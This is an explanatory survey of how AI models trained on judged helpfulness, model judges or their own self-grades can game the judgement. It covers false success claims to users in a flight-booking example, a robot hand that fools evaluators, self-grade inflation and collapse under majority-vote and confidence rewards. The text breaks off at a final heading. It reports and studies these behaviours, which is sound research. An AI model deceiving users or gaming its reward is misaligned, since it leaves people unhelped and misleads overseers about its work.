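# Self-evaluation as a reward signal: how agents trained to be judged helpful can game or manipulate the judgement

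## Why rewarding judged helpfulness is not the same as rewarding help

Developers train AI assistants partly by scoring what they do and adjusting them to score higher. When the aim is a helpful assistant, the score normally records a judgement of whether the assistant helped. That judgement can come from the user, a second AI model, or the assistant itself, which is called self-evaluation. In each case, the user's actual situation affects training only as far as the judge notices it. An assistant can therefore score higher while helping no more than before, or even less. Before chatbots, researchers found early versions of this problem in video games and simulated robots, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

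### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward signal. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the conversation. After a batch of attempts, a learning algorithm changes the policy slightly, raising the probability of actions that earned more reward than usual and lowering the probability of those that earned less. This step is called an update, and training repeats it many times. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for putting a mug in the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

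The intended goal is what the designers want, such as a tidy house or a user who is in fact better off. The proxy is a measurable stand-in for that goal, such as the amount of clutter in view or the user's rating. Training updates depend on the proxy, not on what the designers had in mind. Dharna and colleagues note that a robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log the real measures of a task separately from the training reward. That is easy for a drone's battery level, but there is often no second measure of whether a person got help.

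For an assistant, the loop runs as follows:

1. The agent acts. It writes a reply, or uses a tool such as a booking system.
2. The user's situation changes, or fails to change.
3. A judge sees part of what happened.
4. The judge's verdict becomes a score.
5. The learning algorithm updates the policy towards actions that scored well.

The agent helps at step 2 and is rewarded at step 4, and only the judge's partial view links the two. In chess, the link is reliable because the rules determine who won. Helpfulness rarely has this kind of ground truth, a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

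Different judges miss different things. Users know their own circumstances but usually cannot see what the assistant did outside the chat window, and they may rate it long before the consequences arrive. A model acting as judge can easily read a whole transcript but sees nothing else. Some of these judges are reward models, which learn from past ratings to predict how an output would be rated. When the policy judges itself, its self-grade is another of its outputs, so training can push the grade upwards. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that under simple assumptions inflating that grade is the optimal policy.

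### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to repair a failed flight booking. The assistant can attempt the repair, which works 60% of the time, and report the result truthfully. Or it can do nothing and say the booking is fixed, which the user believes 90% of the time. At the end of the chat, the user judges the assistant, giving a rating of 1 if they think they have a booking and 0 if they don't. Help counts as 1 if the booking exists and 0 otherwise.

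| What the assistant does | Expected rating | Expected help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the repair and reports truthfully | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Only says that the booking is fixed | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | 0 |

Training on the rating favours the false claim. Let *p* be the probability that the policy makes the false claim. The expected rating is 0.6(1 − *p*) + 0.9*p*, which simplifies to 0.6 + 0.3*p*. The expected help is 0.6(1 − *p*). The rating rises with *p* while the help falls, so any update that improves the average rating reduces the expected help. A policy that starts out making the false claim one time in ten averages a rating of 0.63 and delivers 54 bookings per hundred users. If training runs to its end, the policy makes the claim every time and delivers no bookings, but anyone watching only the ratings would see the average rise by more than 40%, to 0.9.

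This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the policy only has to produce the false claim occasionally, by chance, for training updates to reinforce it.

Whether the reward favours honesty depends on the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong or unhelpful outputs that the judge accepts. Suppose honest attempts succeed with probability *s* and the judge accepts a false claim with probability *f*. A false claim then earns more reward on average than an honest attempt whenever *f* is larger than *s*. A user who accepted half of all false claims would still steer this assistant towards honest repairs, which succeed 60% of the time. On a harder task, where repairs work 30% of the time, the same user would reward lying more than honest work. Penalties for exposed lies help, but they must be large. If a success earns 1 point and users detect one lie in ten, the penalty for each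 exposed lie must exceed 3 points before honest repairs with a 60% success rate earn more than lying.

In a mixed strategy that outscores both rows of the table, the assistant attempts the repair and then reports success whatever happened. Its expected rating is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, and its expected help is 0.6, the same as for the honest assistant. But 36 users in every hundred leave believing in a booking that does not exist. A truthful report would have sent them to look for another flight, so even a good measure of tasks completed would miss some of the damage. These figures are invented, but in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a language model learned this kind of lie in a simulated booking service.

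### Goodhart's law

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people try to use them for control. The popular version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when it is used as a target. The most basic is noise. If a rating equals true helpfulness plus random error, the reply with the highest rating is probably one that the judge overrated. Suppose helpfulness and error are independent and both follow bell curves of the same width. Then a reply rated two points above average is, on average, only one point more helpful than average.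 Every measure has some error, so switching to a different one cannot eliminate this problem. Another mechanism is extrapolation, in which ratings may track helpfulness well among ordinary replies but poorly among the strange ones that heavy optimisation produces.

In the remaining two mechanisms, someone changes the measure or its inputs. A teacher who alters grades instead of teaching breaks the link between grades and learning. An agent with its own goals may also exploit a measure that it knows someone else relies on. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras, though the story may be a legend. Reinforcement learning looks much like that bounty, because the designers set the reward and training finds the easiest way to get it.

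The outcome depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, choosing the best-rated reply is still better on average than choosing at random. Rare but enormous overratings are more dangerous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. The two-row booking example is harmful because a false claim earns nearly full marks without providing any help, and training reduces help from 0.6 to zero.

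### Two cases from before language models

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

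The game counted hits correctly during that race, so nobody's judgement failed, but hits were a poor proxy for racing. Dharna and colleagues add that the course was also partly at fault, since the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon.

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. The following year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train on such feedback with a practical amount of human time. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on those predictions while people continued to compare new clips. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons,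 which took less than an hour of human time, although nobody had specified what a good backflip is.

The second case comes from the same work. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp an object. Evaluators watched through a camera and could not easily judge depth. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators estimate distances. The post reports this as an anecdote, with no count of how often it happened.

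Both cases involve older agents that were far simpler than a present-day assistant. The robot hand is more like an assistant that merely looks helpful, because it earned its reward by giving a person the false impression that the task was complete, whereas the boat collected points under a fixed rule. The false claim about the flight booking in the worked example misleads a person in the same way, through a chat window instead of a camera.

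### Where in the loop the failure occurs

Researchers have separate names for these failures, depending roughly on where in the loop they occur. The broadest is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had gathered around 60 examples by then. Many authors call this reward hacking. In the plainest cases, such as the boat, the scoring rule operates as written but rewards the wrong thing.

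In feedback gaming, the agent gets good ratings by flattering, deceiving or manipulating the people who judge it. The false claim about the booking is an example.

In reward tampering, or wireheading, an agent changes the process that measures, computes or reports its reward, and leaves the task undone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that reaches it. In a hypothetical example of the first, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. In a hypothetical example of the second, a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stops driving.

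Researchers define these terms differently. Krakovna and colleagues count reward tampering as a kind of specification gaming, and include as an example of tampering a traffic system that nudges users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming of the reward function from their definition of tampering, yet they call tampering with the function's inputs a kind of gaming. They acknowledge that an agent that puts a picture in front of a camera is hard to classify, because it seems to be tampering even though the camera still works normally. The robot hand is almost the same borderline case, and Africa and Ting classify it as reward hacking but not wireheading. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" because "tampering" suggested to them a deeper and more lasting change in the user, such as a change in values, though they grant that the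 mathematics allows either description. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models (2026)* associates reward hacking with what models learn during training and studies specification gaming as something they do in deployment.

It matters which label applies to a failure because the remedies differ. Africa and Ting argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specified reward, while wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal at all. Neither remedy suits feedback gaming well, because the judge is a person. Designers cannot rewrite a person as they would a faulty scoring rule, and an assistant cannot help that person without influencing what they see and believe.

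## How models are trained on their own and other models' judgements

Human judges are slow and expensive as well as easy to mislead, so AI developers now leave much of the judging to models. The judge may be a separate model or a copy of the model in training. The methods differ in what the judge reads and how its verdict affects training, but all build on the older method of training on human ratings.

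### Why developers use model judges

Training needs a score for every answer the policy produces. As the Chinese company DeepSeek notes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), getting those scores from a reward model has traditionally required extensive human annotation. A model's verdicts cost far less. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a commercial model graded answers to 321 training prompts over five passes for about $12, or less than a cent per prompt per pass.

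The other reason is that help can rarely be checked against a ground truth. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, gives maths and competition coding as typical tasks that can be checked, and writing a research report as a typical one that can't. Most requests to an assistant resemble the research report. Even where a check is possible, writing one can take a lot of work. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of designing a small bolt. An engineer could easily see whether a design meets the specification, but would need a long time to program every rule.

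One argument for model judges is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 to reach 19. Finding (7 × 3) − 2 takes some search, while checking it takes one line of arithmetic. A model might therefore recognise good answers that it seldom writes, and training on those judgements could make it write them more often. The argument is weaker when the evidence lies outside the answer, as it does when a model says it has booked a flight.

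### The starting point: human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the method that taught the simulated robot to do backflips, but on text. People choose between two answers instead of two video clips, and the reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually σ(*r*A − *r*B), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%.

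Developers then freeze the reward model and train the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model that training began with. The constant β scales the penalty for this movement. The penalty discourages the strange answers on which ratings are least reliable.

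Yuan, Pang and colleagues point out in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) that the reward in RLHF already comes from a model, though one that learned from human data. Later methods change where the judge's standards come from, and they differ in how often, if ever, the judge changes during training.

### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. Developers write down a set of principles, the constitution, and a model applies them in two phases:

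1. The model answers a prompt, often one designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. The model criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, then rewrites the answer to fix the fault.
3. Developers train the model to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. The resulting model writes pairs of answers to further prompts, and a model acting as judge picks the one that better fits a principle.
5. A reward model learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

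The first three steps involve no judge or score. In step 4, the judge reads the prompt, both answers and a principle. Its preference affects the policy indirectly, through a reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains. In the original work, the model labelled only harmlessness, and people still labelled helpfulness. That division matters here because a judge can often recognise dangerous instructions by reading them, but can seldom tell from the text of a reply whether it helped.

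In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared AI feedback with human feedback and found that the two performed about equally well, according to Yuan and colleagues. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites other 2023 work on a much shorter constitution, in which the single principle "do what's best for humanity" partly replaced a handwritten list of specific bad traits.

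### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Constitutional AI keeps its reward model fixed, so the judge doesn't improve as the policy does. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, wanted both to improve, so they used one model as both policy and judge.

They began with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers. They also gave it 1,630 examples of judging. An earlier version of the model had written these assessments, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had. Human judgement therefore entered at the start, through this seed data, and each later round ran without it:

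1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5, adding points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average is the answer's score.
4. The best and worst answers form a training pair. If their scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
5. The model trains on the pairs and becomes the judge for the next round.

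The judge reads the user's request, one answer and the grading instructions. The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. DPO skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy to make the winning answer more probable relative to the losing one. Write *w* for the winner and *l* for the loser, π for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ for the probability that the model gave it at the start of the round. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

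−log σ( β [ log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)) ] ).

At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the bracket becomes log 4, about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the value in this experiment, the loss falls to about 0.63.

The formula follows from the RLHF objective. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(*r*/β). Therefore, β log(π/π₀) equals the reward up to a constant that is the same for both answers. Substituting this for *r* in the preference formula gives the DPO loss.

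DPO uses only the order of the two answers. A pair with scores of 5 and 4.67 counts as much as a pair with scores of 5 and 1, so a small grading error in a close pair can reverse the direction of the update.

The work reports three iterations. The first was the seed training on human data, and the second and third used 3,964 and 6,942 self-scored pairs respectively. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% after the first iteration to 15.38% after the second and 20.44% after the third. These models are now old, but the result made self-judgement look practical.

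Some of the gain may reflect length. The average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters over the same iterations, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to be rated higher. They also did their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve in the same way, which they took as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. They left open whether reward hacking could occur in their set-up.

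This experiment uses the self-grades to select training pairs and does not reward the model for giving a high grade. In other designs, the reward is the grade itself, the model's confidence, or its agreement with its own other attempts.

### Rubric rewards

A single score out of 5 hides the judge's reasons. A rubric replaces it with a list of criteria, often written for one particular prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* as

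*r*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ,

where each *s* is the answer's score on one criterion and each *w* is that criterion's weight. The sum can then serve as the reward in the RLHF objective, with the same KL penalty.

A rubric makes the standard explicit, but the judge still needs evidence to apply it. An invented rubric for the flight-booking assistant, for example, gives 0.5 for stating clearly whether the booking exists, 0.3 for a valid booking reference and 0.2 for a brief, polite reply. An honest report that the repair failed earns 0.7. A false claim of success with a made-up reference earns the full 1.0 from a judge that reads only the reply, but 0.2 from one that can also look in the airline's system.

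According to *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), rubric rewards have moved "from a research recipe to a default" and are used for clinical questions, scientific writing and agent tasks. Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an early production example. For tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 writes several answers and then judges them itself, comparing them in pairs against three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency and an objective tone without unwarranted flattery. Human annotators write others for specific kinds of instruction.

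The remaining set has two rules, both meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good answer. The second rule is there because any judge that reads text can be swayed by an argument for a high grade within the answer itself. The critic may weigh most rubrics against its own prior judgement, so the written criteria do not fully determine the verdict.

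To turn rewards into an update, training minimises the average of

(*r* − *r̄* − τ log(π/π_old))²

over the answers to a prompt. Here *r̄* is their mean reward, π_old is the policy that wrote them and τ is a constant that limits the size of the change. The expression is zero when an answer's probability has grown by a factor of e^((*r* − *r̄*)/τ). With τ at 1, an answer that scored half a point above the mean becomes about 1.65 times as likely, and one that scored half a point below becomes about 0.61 times as likely.

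On July 17, 2025, the finished model ranked fifth overall and first among open-source models on LMSYS Arena, a public leaderboard based on blind user votes. Those votes measure approval, and they cannot separate the effect of the critic from that of the rest of the training. The critic applied its rubrics as written, but the rubrics were a poor proxy for good advice. Moonshot reported that they favoured direct answers and penalised phrases such as "I might be wrong", so the model may overstate its certainty on ambiguous questions.

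DeepSeek went further with V4, dropping conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify (*DeepSeek-V4*). Instead, the policy model reasons about an answer under a rubric and then evaluates it, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this produces robust scoring from only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

### Training for beneficial traits

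The broadest reported gains from this kind of reward come from OpenAI. Jagadeesh and colleagues generated realistic conversations, each with its own criteria, in twelve fields including health, law and engineering. The conversations test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risk. In one, a user preparing a blog post cannot find a medical study that the assistant cited, and asks the assistant about it. The criteria reward a clear retraction and penalise invented citations.

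The researchers mixed these conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning as 5% of the data. They compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on ordinary data alone. The trait-trained model scored better on 44 of 53 evaluations outside its training distribution, including tests of sycophancy and reward hacking, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that drew on real user traffic.

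In a control experiment, researchers kept the same conversations but replaced the trait criteria with a reward for general helpfulness and instruction-following. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. The gain therefore came from what the reward measured rather than from the conversations alone.

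Part of the change was greater caution. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But refusals do not explain the whole effect, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only prompts that both models had answered.

These results are good evidence for using carefully chosen criteria but weaker evidence for using model judges, because Jagadeesh and colleagues don't state who or what applied the criteria during training. At this scale it was probably a model, but they give no figures showing how accurate it was or whether its accuracy declined as the policy improved.

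### The assumption behind all of these methods

Each method relies on the judge's verdicts still tracking quality after the policy has been trained to score well on them. A developer can compare the judge's verdicts with human rankings before training, but that comparison covers only the answers in the test set. Training then produces different answers and favours the ones this particular judge scores highly.

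In the self-rewarding experiment, Yuan and colleagues found that their model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the three iterations, which suggests that the judge improved along with the policy. But the rankings covered human-written answers from an existing dataset, so the test did not measure how well the judge assessed the longer answers that the model had since learned to write. Agreement also depended heavily on the wording of the grading instructions. Before any training in judging, it was 65.1% under the chosen instructions and 26.6% under an alternative.

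Simonds and colleagues tested the assumption more directly, on tasks where a program could also check every answer. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on Countdown puzzles. A frozen copy of the same model read each proposed solution, without the surrounding explanation, and marked it correct or incorrect. The model being trained tried several solutions per puzzle, and each update favoured those that scored above the group average.

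The researchers tried four versions of the judge's instructions. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every version, so an accuracy test at that stage would have passed all four. Later, under three of the four, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted. The self-awarded reward then diverged from the true reward, and performance suffered. Under the fourth and most explicit version, the judge remained reliable, and the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program was the judge.

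A policy can improve even when its judge makes mistakes. In a separate experiment on calculus problems, the same model wrongly accepted or rejected about 10% of answers, and the policy still improved. The difference is probably whether the policy can exploit the errors. Random errors slow learning, but if the judge always accepts one kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to produce it.

Developers try to keep the judge reliable in several ways. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to familiar answers. Moonshot keeps updating Kimi K2's critic during training, using fresh answers to problems that a program can check. This grounds the critic's judgements in facts, though learning to spot a wrong proof may not help it spot bad advice. Shan and Shao warn that updating the criteria and the policy together creates risks, including feedback loops and a gradual drift in what the criteria reward.

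A stronger judge may help as well. When Simonds and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge for another small model, that model's score on problems from a university integration contest rose from 50% to 67%. GPT-4o was also less sensitive to the wording of its instructions and harder to fool. The researchers could not tell whether this advantage would last, because as the models being trained improve, their ability to exploit a judge may grow faster than the judge's ability to detect it.

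## When the model's own score is the reward

In the most direct form of self-evaluation, the model sets its own reward. Africa and Ting analysed this case mathematically and then tried it on two language models. In their set-up, the model outputs an answer and a grade for it between 0 and 1, and that grade is the reward, regardless of the answer's quality.

### Why inflating the grade is the optimal policy

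The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. One action always earns the maximum reward of 1. Here, that action is giving the answer a grade of 1.
2. Honest work earns at most *r* per step on average, where *r* is less than 1. An honest model falls short of full marks because its answers are imperfect.
3. The inflating action is available in every situation.

Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), so a reward two steps away counts for γ² of its value.

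An agent that inflates its grade at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because no step pays more than 1. Suppose instead that the agent works honestly for one step and then follows the best policy available. It collects at most *r* now and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. It therefore falls short by at least

1/(1 − γ) − [*r* + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − *r*.

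With *r* at 0.2 and γ at 0.9, constant inflation is worth 10. One honest step followed by inflation is worth at most 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2, a loss of 0.8. Permanent honesty is worth at most 2. The loss from a single honest step doesn't depend on γ, so the result holds for both short-sighted and far-sighted agents. The loss is greatest on tasks that the model does badly. If honest work scored 0.9, the loss would be only 0.1.

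The result concerns only the grade. A good summary and a page of nonsense earn the same reward if both get a grade of 1, so the reward stops favouring good answers but doesn't favour bad ones either.

The lemma also describes the best policy but doesn't show that training will find it. A policy that never gave itself the top score would never learn to, but most models will sometimes do so. Training may be slower to find an exploit that requires a long sequence of unusual actions.

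There is also no one checking the model's grades. Suppose auditors examine one answer in ten and replace its self-grade with its true quality. For an answer worth 0.2, an inflated grade of 1 still earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 on average, while an honest grade earns 0.2. Correcting the grades ties a tenth of the reward to the quality of the answer, but inflation still earns more. As with the false booking claims, honesty earns more only if auditors also impose a large penalty when they catch an inflated grade, here more than 7.2 points.

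### What two small models learned

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open-weight models, on three tasks. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. The ground truth for a summary was its ROUGE score, which measures how far its wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The researchers compared three conditions:

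| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Result on summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Ground truth | Reward and accuracy both about 0.20 |
| Honest | Yes | Ground truth | Self-grades about 0.55 above accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The self-grade | Reward about 0.95, accuracy about 0.05; self-grades about 0.92 above accuracy |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts and the same two steps, an answer followed by a grade, so any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward. On summarisation, self-grades were inflated by 0.55 without that link and by about 0.37 more with it, so more than half of the total inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative, but in the Selfgrade condition self-grades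 on film reviews exceeded accuracy by about 0.20.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summarisation because the task is ambiguous, so honest work gets little reward and a guaranteed full score is more attractive early in training. This fits the lemma, in which the advantage of inflating is 1 − *r*. But the choice of ROUGE complicates the comparison. A good summary worded differently from the reference gets a low ROUGE score, so a model that fairly gave it 0.7 would count as inflating. The fall in accuracy from about 0.20 to 0.05 is harder to explain this way, since both figures use the same measure.

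Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks in the Selfgrade condition. Each update reinforced the answer and the grade together, so whatever text came before a high grade became more likely, which is probably why the answers got worse. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflation as additive sources of reward, but accuracy earned no reward in this condition. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do the sums and training didn't remove the ability.

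The experiment is good evidence that models of this size quickly find an exploit as easy as writing a high number. It involved only two models and short runs, and it doesn't show what a much larger model would do with a less obvious exploit. For these models, ignoring the self-grade was enough to remove the inflation that the reward had caused. Africa and Ting warn that this may not last, because a model that understands its situation could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades don't affect its reward.

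### Agreement and confidence as rewards

Few developers would let a model set its own reward directly, but many researchers have tried less direct versions, in which a program computes the reward from the model's behaviour. Most of this work is on mathematics and code, where correct answers exist but are expensive to collect.

One such reward is agreement among the policy's own answers. The policy attempts the same problem several times, and the most common final answer stands in for the correct one. Each attempt earns 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reasoning is that wrong attempts tend to reach different answers while correct ones reach the same answer, so the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

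Suppose ten attempts at a problem give 12 five times, 15 three times and 9 twice, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. If the correct answer is 12, every reward is right. If it is 15, the five attempts that gave 12 get 1 and the three correct attempts get 0, so eight of the ten rewards are wrong. A softer rule gives each attempt a reward equal to the share of attempts with the same answer, here 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2. This cuts the average error from 0.8 to 0.5 when the correct answer is 15, but raises it from zero to 0.38 when the correct answer is 12.

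Another reward is the model's confidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty:

self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of KL(*U*, *p*),

where *p* is the model's distribution over the next token, *U* gives every token the same probability, and KL is the same divergence as in the KL penalty. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, self-certainty is 0 if all four are equally likely. It is about 0.43 if one token has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, and about 2.08 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. Related rewards use the probability of the text that the model actually wrote, or the gap between its two likeliest tokens. None of them involves any check on whether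 the answer is true.

Even so, these rewards often work at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on majority votes alone. Its accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked at roughly double the starting model's, whichever of three problem sets it was trained on. With two of these training sets, it essentially matched the best results of training on correct answers.

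Rewarding a model's confidence also improved its scores. Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding one for self-certainty and the other for correct answers. On a standard mathematics test, the score rose from 54.4% to 61.2% for the version rewarded for self-certainty and to 63.6% for the version rewarded for correct answers. On a programming test, which neither version had trained for, the self-certainty version rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the other fell to 8.5%.

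### How these rewards collapse

The third problem set Shafayat and colleagues used was DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems. Accuracy climbed for 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply just as the majority-vote reward jumped. The researchers found that the model was producing strings of almost random tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. A similar decline appeared on one of the other sets after more than two passes through the data.

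A policy that gives the same answer to every question is optimal under this reward, because all its attempts match the majority and earn 1. Honest attempts earn reward only to the extent that they agree. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Like the inflated grade in Africa and Ting's lemma, the fixed answer is available for every question and always earns the full reward once the policy has settled on it.

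This exploit is harder to find than an inflated grade. One attempt that answers "0" while the others answer 12 gets no reward, so the trick is rewarded only after it has become common. That may explain why the collapse comes late and suddenly, and why it comes sooner with difficult problems, as Shafayat and colleagues observed. When honest answers are widely scattered, a stock answer can win the vote with only a few attempts.

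*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on a small Qwen model. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favors short answers, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of each token. At 99% per token, a ten-token answer has a probability of about 90% and a hundred-token answer about 37%. With this reward, the model learned to write very short answers. Rewards that average uncertainty over the tokens led to repetitive text instead, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting. The researchers tuned each method and combined the most stable settings, but training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

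He and colleagues expected that averaging over the tokens would reduce the bias towards short answers, but results from programming suggest that it doesn't do so reliably. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model with four confidence rewards, each averaged over the tokens. Within 100 steps, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while responses under a reward based on real test cases stayed at around 5,300. With one confidence reward, the model scored 16.6% on the main programming test by step 30, ahead of the 15.4% it reached with the test-case reward at step 100, but none of the confidence rewards produced lasting gains. With self-certainty, the score had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Models that switched to verified rewards after some confidence training did not do significantly better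 than models that used verified rewards throughout.

A frozen copy of the model cannot drift along with the policy, but the evidence on whether it gives a safer reward depends on what is frozen. Shafayat and colleagues computed majority answers once, from the starting model, and trained on that fixed list. Training became stable, and performance was comparable to the original method's. Zhao and colleagues froze the confidence scorer instead, and after about 100 updates the policy learned to exploit it by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the average confidence while accuracy collapsed. A scorer that changed along with the policy stayed stable in the same test. A fixed scorer, unlike a fixed list of answers, evaluates the policy's new text, so the policy can learn to produce text that the scorer overrates.

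### Why majority voting often works at first

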